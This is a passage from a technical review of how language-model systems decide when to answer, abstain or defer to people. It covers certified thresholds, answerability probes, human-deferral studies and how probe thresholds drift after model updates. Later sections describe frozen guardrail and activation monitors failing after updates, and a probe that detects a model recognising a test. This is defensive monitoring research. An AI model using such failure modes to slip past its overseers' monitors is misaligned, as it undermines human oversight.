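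Meeting both budgets doesn't make the system's answers reliable. Llama's sample had 150 unanswerable questions, about 87 wrong answers and 63 right ones. A system at the limit of both budgets would answer about 22 of the unanswerable questions and give 44 of the wrong answers. If it kept 75% of the right answers, or about 47, its selective risk would be about 58%, counting any answer to an unanswerable question as an error. Llama did much better on the certification data, where it answered none of the 41 unanswerable questions and gave 3 of the 18 wrong answers. At those rates, selective risk would be about 23%.

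An advantage of separate budgets over a single limit on selective risk is that each budget applies within its own class, so it doesn't depend on how common unanswerable questions are. Unanswerable questions made up half of this sample and would usually be rarer in practice.

### How often the certificates held

Wagner repeated the whole procedure 100 times for the four smaller models, each time dividing the same questions differently. The two-threshold rule was certified in 18 runs for Gemma, 32 for Qwen 3B, 22 for Qwen 7B and 68 for Llama. No certified rule exceeded the limit for unanswerable questions on the test data. One run for Gemma and one for Qwen 7B exceeded the limit for wrong answers.

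The certificates therefore held up well, although the runs weren't independent tests, because they reused the same few hundred questions. Llama's coverage averaged 59% in the audit, so the 75% in the main result came from a favourable split.

On CREPE, Wagner certified a threshold on the answerability score alone. Certification required 95% confidence that the system would answer at most 15% of false-premise questions. Four models passed. Qwen 14B failed because it answered 8 of the 77 false-premise questions in its certification set, which gives an upper bound of 18%. To pass, it could have answered no more than six. On the test set it answered 6 of 91, or 6.6%, so the threshold may well have been safe, but the certification set was too small to establish that. In the audit, the four smaller models earned a CREPE certificate in 45 to 55 of the 100 runs, and at most 4% of those certificates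 failed on the test data.

The four models that passed certification on CREPE answered only 9% to 25% of the sound questions. Out of 1,000 questions at CREPE's natural rate of false premises, Llama would answer about 188 of the 750 sound questions and 19 of the 250 with a false premise. This would cut the share of false premises among answered questions from 25% to about 9%, but it would leave three-quarters of the sound questions unanswered.

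### Checking the premise instead of abstaining

A system could also respond to a low answerability score by having the model correct the question's premise. Wagner tested this on 120 false-premise and 120 sound questions from CREPE, none of which had been used to train the probe. Wagner instructed the model to point out any false assumption instead of answering, and did so for every question, for a random 35%, or for the 35% that the probe rated least answerable.

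| Instruction given for | Llama 8B: false premises challenged | Llama 8B: sound questions challenged | Qwen 7B: false premises challenged | Qwen 7B: sound questions challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every question | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| Random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| 35% chosen by the probe | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

The models challenged questions only when given the instruction, and they then challenged many sound ones too. Llama, for example, wrongly denied that Neosporin is an antibiotic. The probe made the challenges more selective, though it also left more false premises unchallenged. Wagner describes the improvement as roughly tripling precision, but the share of Llama's challenges that addressed a false premise rose only from 56% to 75%.

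The share of justified challenges would be lower in ordinary use, where false premises are rarer. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) labelled 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found false premises in about 13%. At that rate, 31% of Llama's challenges would be justified with the probe and 16% without it.

Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off on four benchmarks, where methods that caught more false premises usually rejected more sound questions. They traced the trade-off to fact-checking. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash without outside sources rejected 93% of false premises but accepted only 33% of true ones.

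A model can be right to challenge a question's premise and still give a wrong correction. When Wagner gave the instruction for every question, Llama correctly challenged 47% of the false-premise questions and Qwen 61%, as judged by an automatic comparison with CREPE's reference corrections.

### Whether the signal carries over to other questions

*The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found a signal of answerability in hidden states before Wagner did. The models it tested usually answered questions even when the passage they were given didn't contain the answer, but probes on their hidden states detected the unanswerable questions with an F1 above 75. Erasing the signal from one model's hidden states cut the F1 of its own abstentions from 50 to 31, so the model was using the signal to some extent. Mentioning in the prompt that a question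 might be unanswerable raised F1 by up to 80 points.

Reasoning models show a similar gap between their internal signals and their behaviour. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), most probes could tell by the end of the reasoning, with over 80% accuracy, whether a mathematics problem had missing or faulty information. A method that monitored this signal and intervened raised one model's abstention rate on such problems from 17% to 61%, and its accuracy on solvable problems fell by only one point.

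*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) tests a difference-of-averages probe, built from questions about passages, on SelfAware and CREPE. With the original threshold, F1 was 46–57 on SelfAware and 36–46 on CREPE. Resetting only the threshold raised F1 to 71–79 on SelfAware and 59–62 on CREPE. Much of the apparent failure on SelfAware therefore came from the threshold, while on CREPE the signal itself was also weaker.

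In other results, probes transferred less consistently between datasets. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, found that probes trained on one answerability dataset varied widely in accuracy on others. Kamiński and colleagues found that probes transferred well between two sets of mathematics problems with missing information (AUROC 0.77 to 0.97), but those trained on SelfAware were close to chance on one of these sets (0.46 to 0.57). Removing vocabulary cues improved transfer from SelfAware in some models, so it is unclear whether models represent these kinds of unanswerability separately.

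Kamiński and colleagues also used probes to decide when four models should abstain, always testing a probe on a kind of question it hadn't been trained on. For the two models they examined in detail, the threshold rejected 94% to 99% of the mathematics problems and none of the questions about passages, although the scores usually ranked questions better than chance within each dataset. Using the probes led to better decisions than letting the models answer everything, but a one-line instruction to abstain when unsure beat the probes by 5 to 9 percentage points.

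## Deferring to people

When a system defers a question, a person has to spend time answering it and may get it wrong. A system can therefore meet a strict error target on its own answers and still do badly overall.

### What a deferral costs

Chow's rule for trading errors against refusals, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), follows directly from their costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs 10, a deferral costs 1 and a right answer costs nothing. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, showing it costs 10 × (1 − p) on average. The system should answer when this is no more than the cost of deferring:

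10 × (1 − p) ≤ 1, which means p ≥ 0.90

With an error cost e and a deferral cost d, the threshold is 1 − d/e.

The rule compares p with a fixed number, so p has to be calibrated. Microsoft-Decision-1 scored 15 vignette answers at 0.90 or above, and four of them were wrong. At these costs, showing all 15 would cost 40, while deferring them all would cost 15. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

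A certified threshold needs only a ranking and labelled answers. With the same labels, an operator can add up the penalties for deferrals and errors at each threshold and choose the threshold with the lowest total, although this carries no guarantee. For the ten invented answers near the start, the total is 7 at a threshold of 0.90 (seven deferrals and no errors) and 14 at a threshold of 0.60 (four deferrals and one error). The altered scores change the thresholds but not the totals.

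### The error of the whole system

If c is coverage, r is selective risk and h is the rate at which people get the deferred cases wrong, then

system error = c × r + (1 − c) × h

Suppose a system answers 70% of questions with a selective risk of 5% and defers the rest to people, who get 20% of them wrong. The system error is 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 9.5%. Suppose also that people would get 10% wrong across all questions. An operator might use that average for h and predict an error of 6.5%, which is too low because the deferred questions are harder than usual. People working alone would have an error of 10%, so the system saves 70% of their work but barely improves accuracy.

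A certificate for the model's answers limits r but not h. Deferring more can raise the system error while lowering selective risk. Suppose the model has an 85% chance of being right about a case just above the threshold, and people are right about such cases 80% of the time. Deferring the case removes one of the model's riskier answers but raises the chance of a wrong final answer from 15% to 20%.

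### Learning who is more likely to be right

Chow's fixed deferral cost leaves out how well the person would do. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) writes the cost as a penalty if the expert is wrong plus a fixed fee for asking. If any error costs 10, the fee is 1 and the person is right with probability q, the system should answer when

10 × (1 − p) ≤ 10 × (1 − q) + 1, which means p ≥ q − 0.10

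The threshold is 85% for a case the person would get right 95% of the time, and 50% for one the person would get right 60% of the time.

Learning to defer trains a system to make this comparison. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras and colleagues (2018) compared it with rejection learning, which ignores the strengths and weaknesses of the decision-maker who takes over. The model that learned to defer was more accurate at every deferral rate, and the best such models outperformed both the decision-maker and a model working alone.

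Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the classifier one extra output, "defer", and train it on cases with known answers and a record of what the expert decided. Their basic loss for each case is

loss = −log s(right answer) − E × log s(defer)

where s is the share of probability the classifier gives to an output, and E is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. Suppose three possible answers have chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the expert is right 80% of the time on such cases. The loss is lowest when the outputs are proportional to 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.8, or about 33%, 17%, 6% and 44%. "Defer" is the largest, so the system defers.

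Learning when to defer to an expert takes more data than learning an ordinary abstention rule, because someone has to record the expert's decisions as well as the right answers. The usual theory treats the expert as a fixed predictor whose accuracy doesn't depend on which cases the system defers.

### A medical example

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind that learns when to rely on an AI system's reading of a medical image and when to defer to clinicians. It is designed to work with any existing diagnostic model and needs only the confidence score from that model. CoDoC is trained on the score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis for each case. At each score, it estimates whether deferring would improve accuracy, given how the operator weighs missed disease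 against false alarms.

CoDoC smooths the data before deciding which scores to defer on. A simpler method would search for the range of scores where deferring works best, but with few positive cases, many ranges do equally well on the training data, and some of them will fail on new patients.

The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, where two readers interpret each scan and sometimes ask for a third opinion.

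| Who reads the scan | Cancers found | Women without cancer cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

In both CoDoC rows, deferred scans went through the normal two-reader process. The last setting lowered the false alarm rate from 3.9% to 3.1%, a reduction of about a fifth (the abstract gives 25%), and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%.

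In tuberculosis screening, CoDoC improved on both the clinicians and the AI for three of five commercial systems. For the other two, no deferral rule using the confidence score could have achieved a significant improvement. An internal signal would help there only if it showed where clinicians are right and the model is wrong. In another medical study, *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at diagnosing early liver fibrosis. Combining the two cut the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%.

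The clinicians' opinions in the mammography test came from historical records, and Google DeepMind (2023) describes the setting as hypothetical. The clinicians had not been told that an AI system had declined a case, and being told this can change what people decide.

### How people respond to a deferral

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). Each clinician decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can be caused by pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of them. After three cases without AI, one group saw the AI's predictions for all three causes, while the other saw "the model defers to you" in place of the predictions that were probably wrong. The table covers only the decisions for which the system identified a potentially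 harmful prediction.

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% is statistically significant, but the fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% is not. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the model had found nothing, although they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't. The predictions that remained on screen may have drawn their attention to the other causes. Every clinician saw the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness could also have contributed.

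A better abstention signal wouldn't fix this. Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to choose what to withhold, and only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. The study doesn't show how clinicians would respond to a different message, such as one giving the model's probability.

Deferral may also give a reviewer far more of one kind of case than expected. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training images. When the methods deferred about 10% of all cases, they deferred 38% to 48% of the rarer class.

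They then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images as smooth or not smooth. Average accuracy was 75% when the two classes were equally common, and 65% or 66% when one class made up 90% of the images. People did worse on the common class, correctly identifying 62% of smooth galaxies when most images were smooth, compared with 72% in the balanced set. After a long run of identical answers, people in the lopsided groups were more likely to switch to a wrong one, perhaps because they expected a more even mix. With both classes weighted equally, accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, but an operator's h depends on the actual mix, and in this experiment it rose from 25% to about 35%.

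Showing people the model's rejected answer can influence their own. Pesenti and colleagues cite an experiment by Bondi and colleagues in which people's judgements of deferred cases moved towards the model's prediction when they could see it. Seeing the answer may also make people less willing to decline a question themselves. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong.

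Abstention also affects how people treat the answers a system gives. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight financial decisions with AI advice. For one group, the AI withheld its advice on two randomly chosen decisions. In the last two decisions, both groups received the same kind of sound advice. Among people who rated themselves as knowledgeable, 53.3% of the abstention group switched to the recommended option, compared with 38.2% of the group that always got advice. Among the others, 68.1% of the abstention group switched, compared with 73.4% of the group that always got advice, a difference that could be due to chance.

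Abstention alone may not explain these effects. In cases where the first group got no advice, the second group got a recommendation for an equally good alternative, even if they had already chosen well. This may have annoyed confident users and made them less receptive to later advice.

### When reviewers run out of time

An abstention rule can send people more questions than they can handle. Suppose 100 questions arrive each hour and reviewers can answer 20. If a certified threshold gives 70% coverage, 30 questions go to reviewers and the backlog grows by 10 an hour. The operator can add reviewers, leave some questions unanswered, or lower the threshold until coverage reaches 80%, which may invalidate the certificate.

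A queue also lowers the threshold in Chow's rule. If waiting raises the penalty for a deferral from 1 to 3, the threshold falls from 90% to 70%. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a language model that defers to busy experts, where the penalty for each deferral depends on the current state of the system. The system learns from the experts' answers, which arrive late and only for the cases it deferred. To check whether the model's own answers are still accurate, an operator has to have some of those reviewed as well.

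Tiredness can raise h as well as the cost. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) presents a method that tracks how much work a person has done, lets the person's accuracy depend on it, and keeps the workload between a lower and an upper limit. Pesenti and colleagues found no decline in accuracy over 150 galaxy images, but accuracy could decline over a working day of difficult medical or legal cases. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most methods that account for workload learn from past data and do not update their estimates of each person's ability as the work proceeds.

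### Whether a trace helps the reviewer

The system could give the reviewer a reasoning trace along with the question, or mark a step that looks wrong. No study appears to have tested whether reviewers answer more accurately when given a trace decoded from a model's hidden states or a step flagged using its circuits. The closest evidence is about written reasoning.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people reasoning by GPT-5 in six formats and planted one error in some of the traces. These are the results for four of the formats:

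| Format | Planted error located | False alarms on correct traces | Favourite format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| A plan, then the solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| A general template, then the solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

The most popular format was one of the worst for finding errors, so people's preferences are a poor guide to what helps them check an answer. Each person judged each format only once in this task, so the difference in false alarms between plain steps and smaller problems is a difference of about three people. The differences in locating errors are much larger.

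That weakens several other favourable results. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) reports that people found reasoning more useful and easier to work with when it consisted of self-contained steps. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated the comprehensibility of DeepSeek R1's raw reasoning at 3.46 on average, and that of summaries of it at 4.55. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) is closer to internal signals because it explains a model's components, but its user study also collected only subjective ratings.

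False flags can waste a reviewer's time. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool that flags suspect sentences in written reasoning. The tool caught 80% of the wrong sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. Sixteen users rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating errors, but this doesn't show that they judged the answers more accurately. On school word problems, the strict setting of Zhao and colleagues' circuit method would produce an even higher proportion of false flags.

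A decoded trace may help a reviewer find a wrong step, as in the problem about Bailey's money. But it also shows the reviewer the model's answer, and a reviewer who misses the mistake may be more inclined to accept that answer.

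## When the inputs or the model change

A certified threshold can stop working even if no one changes it, because the certificate depends on future cases being exchangeable with the calibration set. This condition fails if people start asking different questions, or if a developer updates the model while the operator keeps the old probe and threshold.

### New questions

In the earlier example, 90% of the system's answers are about common diseases, and 2% of those are wrong. The other 10% are about rare diseases, and 32% of those are wrong. The overall error rate is 5%. If the share of answers about rare diseases rises to 30%, the error rate becomes 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 32% = 11%. The system no longer meets its 5% guarantee, even though the model is as accurate as before on each kind of question.

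Statisticians call it covariate shift when the mix of questions changes but the chance of a right answer to any particular question stays the same. That chance can also change, as when a new guideline replaces a treatment and the model's old recommendation becomes wrong, even though the question and the score are the same.

New questions can also weaken the ranking, as they did for the circuit classifiers and for the answerability probes on CREPE. But some probes carry over well. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes on one multiple-choice benchmark to predict which option a model would choose, then applied them to GPQA-Diamond. The unchanged probes correctly predicted DeepSeek R1's choice on 67.77% of the questions, and probes fine-tuned on 19 labelled examples did so on 67.78%. Those examples may have been too few to improve the probes, which also don't predict whether the model's answer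 is correct.

### The same ranking with more errors

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right. The probe's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 2 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. The system shows every answer that scores at least 2. An update to the model then raises or lowers all the scores by 1.

| Change in scores | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Coverage | Selective risk | AUROC |
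|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 5 | 40% | 1.1% | 0.92 |
| +1 | 673 | 32 | 70% | 4.5% | 0.92 |
| −1 | 127 | 0 or 1 | 13% | 0.2% | 0.92 |

AUROC stays the same, as in the ten-answer example near the start, but the upward shift quadruples selective risk, and the downward shift makes the system withhold most of its right answers. An operator could notice the change in coverage without labels but couldn't identify the cause from it, because coverage also rises when a model improves.

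### Frozen probes on updated models

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) study how often this happens in practice. Their guardrail probes flag harmful prompts. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, froze the probe and threshold, and ran the same prompts through an updated model.

They tested 16 public updates to models with up to 9 billion parameters, two of them on two sets of prompts, for 18 tests in all. In six updates, post-training turned a base model, which only continues text, into an instruct model, which follows instructions. One update replaced the Llama 3 base model with Llama 3.1. The other nine were new releases of instruct models or single steps of post-training.

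The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between those limits in seven. AUROC never moved by more than 0.006. These are some of the results:

| Update | False-alarm rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
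| OLMo 2 7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base models | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo 2 7B, supervised fine-tuning to preference training | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio of 17.4 is an average over many random divisions of the prompts, so it differs from the ratio of these two rates. In the last row, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from about three-quarters to just over a third.

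Eight of the nine tests failed in the group with the base-to-instruct updates, compared with three of nine in the other group. The groups also differed in prompt format. In the first group, even instruct models got raw text without their usual chat formatting, so the gap doesn't show by itself that turning a base model into an instruct model does the most damage. The results also depend on which tokens the probe reads. When Shire and Kim read the second group's hidden states at the last token instead of averaging over the user's message, different updates failed.

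A looser target helped somewhat. With thresholds set to flag 5% of harmless prompts, six of the 18 tests went wrong instead of eleven.

The damage was mostly a shift and stretch of the scores. Shire and Kim modelled each harmless prompt's new score as

new score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those after it. In the second group, this predicted the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 combinations of update and layer. A shift alone did so in 46.

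Fine-tuning Mistral 7B on safety data moved the false-alarm rate more than five times as far from its target as fine-tuning it on general instructions did. The shift was largest after 25 training steps, the shortest run, so an operator can't assume that a brief update is harmless. Each result comes from a single training run.

### What realignment repairs

An operator can try to translate the new model's hidden states into the old model's through realignment. The operator runs the same unlabeled prompts through both models, learns a map from the new states to the old ones, and applies the old probe and threshold to the mapped states.

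In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), realignment repaired all 111 of the damaged probes that needed it. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered at least half of its lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose back above 0.70.

That criterion doesn't involve the threshold. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map in 27 tests, the 18 above and nine on models they had fine-tuned. The false-alarm rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with a general linear map, and in 13 with a map restricted to rotations. AUROC stayed high, but it had also been high before the repair.

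Resetting the threshold was simpler and worked better. This meant scoring 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the updated model and moving the threshold until it flagged 1% of them. In the first group of tests, the reset brought the average false-alarm rate on other prompts to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. It doesn't restore the old detection rate. For the updated Mistral model, the rate was 35.1% after the reset, compared with 39.6% before the update. The stored prompts also have to be harmless. When ten of the 1,000 were high-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold caught fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.

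### From guardrails to correctness

A threshold on a correctness probe has the same problem, but with the opposite effect. When the probe's scores rise, the system shows more wrong answers, whereas a guardrail whose scores rise blocks more harmless prompts.

Suppose a correctness probe accepted right answers at the rate the guardrail on Mistral 7B flagged harmful prompts, and wrong answers at the rate it flagged harmless ones. If the model got 800 of 1,000 questions right, the system would show 317 right answers and 2 wrong ones before the update, and 633 right and 30 wrong after it. Selective risk would rise from 0.6% to 4.6%. The rise would be smaller if the new model were also more accurate.

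This repair is harder to apply to abstention. A harmless prompt is still harmless after a model update, so its label is still valid. But the updated model may answer a question differently, and somebody has to grade each answer that has changed.

Shire and Kim cite a more direct test, *Rankings Survive, Scales Drift* (2026), which studied probes that predict a vision-language model's errors. Post-training mostly shifted the probes' scores without changing their ranking, so the probabilities became less accurate. The study also shows that no correction based on unlabelled scores alone can calibrate the probabilities after every update. For example, if all the scores go up, the operator can't tell from them whether the model has improved or the scale has moved.

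*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) also tested correctness probes during pretraining, the stage that produces a base model. It trained the probes on early versions of Apertus 8B and tested them on later ones, where their AUROC was between 0.716 and 0.768. The paper goes too far in calling the link between hidden states and correctness an invariant property of the architecture. It tested one type of training, and AUROC doesn't show whether a threshold chosen on the early versions would still work on the later ones.

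### When the ranking fails too

Duan found much larger drops in AUROC than Shire and Kim did. Duan froze linear probes for four safety tasks on two instruct models and then updated the models. Some updates were quantization, which stores weights less precisely to save memory. Others were fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, or with QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model.

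| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three types | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1% to 3% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% |

The loss also depended on the task. Probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe. Duan didn't measure the false-alarm rate at a frozen threshold, so the good results for quantization don't show that old thresholds still work on a quantized model.

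The studies may differ partly because their probes read different tokens. Duan's probes used the last token of the prompt, while Shire and Kim's averaged over many tokens. *Represented but misread* (2026) moved probes between base models and their post-trained versions. The probes lost little performance when they read the tokens of a text, but at the last token of the prompt, where the model starts its answer, they lost more in deeper layers. Many correctness probes read that last token, so they may be more fragile than probes that read other tokens.

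In most of these cases, the information is still present inside the model. In Duan's tests, a probe refitted on the updated model recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. *Represented but misread* likewise found that refitted probes could detect what the old ones missed.

The largest change seems to come when a base model first goes through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on example responses. Shire and Kim describe *Fighting the Drift* (2026), which followed OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 4B through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, and tested frozen probes after each stage. Most of the gap between the frozen probes and refitted ones appeared after the supervised stage. Realignment without labels closed much of the gap, but it sometimes did worse than refitting the probe, and sometimes worse than keeping the old one.

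*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in a probe that detects whether a model recognizes a test. In 7-billion-parameter OLMo models, the probe's direction differed by about 44 degrees between the base model and the post-trained model. The directions at the supervised, preference and final stages were within 4 degrees of each other. A probe fitted after supervised fine-tuning is therefore more likely to keep working after later stages than one fitted on the base model, but its threshold still needs checking.

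### Reweighting the calibration set

When only the mix of questions changes, an operator can correct for it without new labels. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues give each calibration question the weight

w(x) = how common x is among the new questions / how common it was among the old ones

and compute the cutoff from the weighted scores. The new question gets a weight too, and the method treats its unknown score as the worst possible.

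In the disease example, answers about common diseases get a weight of 0.7/0.9 = 0.78, and answers about rare diseases get 0.3/0.1 = 3. Suppose the calibration set has 900 accepted answers about common diseases, with 18 errors, and 100 about rare ones, with 32 errors. The weighted error rate is (18 × 0.78 + 32 × 3)/1,000 = 11%, which is the true rate after the change. The operator can then look for a stricter threshold that brings the rate back to 5%.

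Weighting makes the estimate less precise because a few answers count heavily. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², which gives about 690 here instead of 1,000.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on predictions of the noise from aircraft wing sections, using intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The intervals contained it 90.2% of the time when the inputs had not shifted and 82.2% when they had. Using the correct weights raised the second figure to 90.8%.

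The operator has to know the weights or estimate them from many unlabelled new questions. Every kind of new question must also appear in the calibration set, since a missing kind can't be given more weight. And the chance of a right answer to each question must stay the same, so the method doesn't help with a model update. If the questions haven't changed, every weight is 1 and the correction does nothing.

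### When the change is unknown

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, drop the assumption that the operator knows how the data have changed. The operator chooses a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration question in advance, usually giving recent questions more. For prediction sets that should contain the right answer with probability 1 − α, the actual probability falls short by at most

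Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole dataset and its distribution after calibration question i and the new question swap places. This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event. If the questions are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions that the two questions come from.

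Suppose 100 recent calibration questions are each at a distance of 0.01 from the new question, and 100 old ones are each at a distance of 0.10. With equal weights, the guarantee can weaken by up to (100 × 0.02 + 100 × 0.20)/201, or 10.9 percentage points. Lowering the weight of the old questions to 0.1 reduces this maximum to 3.6 points.

Operators can run the method without knowing how the data have shifted, but calculating the bound requires the distances, which they rarely know. The bound is therefore mainly a reason to favour recent data. If the data are exchangeable, the full guarantee still holds.

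Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter version that compares only the scores used to build the sets. Under this version, a change that leaves those scores the same, such as a new writing style that doesn't affect the probe's output, doesn't weaken the guarantee. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the approach from prediction sets to other losses, which can include the share of questions that a system answers wrongly.

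Giving more weight to recent calibration answers helps little right after a model update, because all of those answers come from the old model until someone labels answers from the new one.

### Learning from the answers people see

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) describes a third method, which adjusts the threshold continuously and needs no separate calibration set. Its only feedback is a thumbs up or down on each answer the system shows, so when the system abstains, the method gets no information about whether the answer would have been right.

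For each question, the method picks a threshold at random from a fixed list, favouring those that have done well so far. It then gives each outcome a penalty. If λ controls how much errors matter and α is the target selective risk, the penalties are

- 0 for showing a right answer;
- (1 + λα)/(1 + λ) for abstaining;
- λ/(1 + λ) for showing a wrong answer.

For 10,000 questions, the recommended λ is 100, the square root of the number of questions. With a 5% target, the loss is then 0.06 for abstaining and 0.99 for a wrong answer. Under Chow's rule, the system should answer when it has at least a 94% chance of being right.

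A single response provides information about many thresholds. If an answer with a score of 0.8 gets a thumbs down, the method penalizes every threshold of 0.8 or lower, because the system would have shown the same bad answer at any of them. If the system abstains, it would also have abstained at any threshold above the score.

The guarantee covers any sequence of questions and feedback, even one chosen to make the method fail. It limits excess errors, meaning wrong answers beyond α times the number of answers shown. This excess grows no faster than the square root of the number of questions, so its share of all questions shrinks towards zero.

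If a system rarely answers, a method that adjusts its threshold from user feedback can take a long time to bring the error rate down to the target. If the target is 5% and the system makes 100 more errors than that allows over 10,000 questions, selective risk (the error rate among answered questions) is 7% when it has answered 5,000 of them and 15% when it has answered 1,000. The system may also make many errors just after a model update, while the threshold is still adjusting. The method controls only the error rate that users report, so the true rate can be well above the target if they approve of convincing wrong answers.

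### A new threshold or a new probe

An operator needs a new threshold when the scores have shifted, and a refitted probe when the ranking has become worse. Refitting changes the scale of the scores, so it always requires a new threshold too.

| Change | What to do | New labelled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions in new proportions | Reweight the calibration set | None, if the proportions are known |
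| A new kind of question | Check the ranking, then set a new threshold or refit | At least 45 accepted answers, plus about 160 or more for a refit |
| Quantization | Keep the probe and recertify the threshold | At least 45 accepted answers |
| Fine-tuning or a new version of the same model | Set a new threshold, and refit if the ranking has got worse | At least 45 accepted answers, plus about 160 or more for a refit |
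| A model with a different architecture | Refit and set a new threshold | Both |

Refitting a probe takes about 160 labelled questions, based on Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probes on simple factual questions, and harder subjects may need many more. Certifying an error rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence takes at least 45 accepted answers, all of them correct. If the system accepts 25% of its answers, that requires about 180 labelled questions. The two sets must be separate, so refitting and certifying together take about 340 labels in a favourable case.

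Refitting a probe that still ranks answers well improves it little. In Shire and Kim's tests, refitting changed AUROC by a median of 0.002. But it's hard to tell from a small sample whether the ranking has got worse. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.09, so a drop of 0.05 could easily go unnoticed. With 500 of each, the margin is about 0.03.

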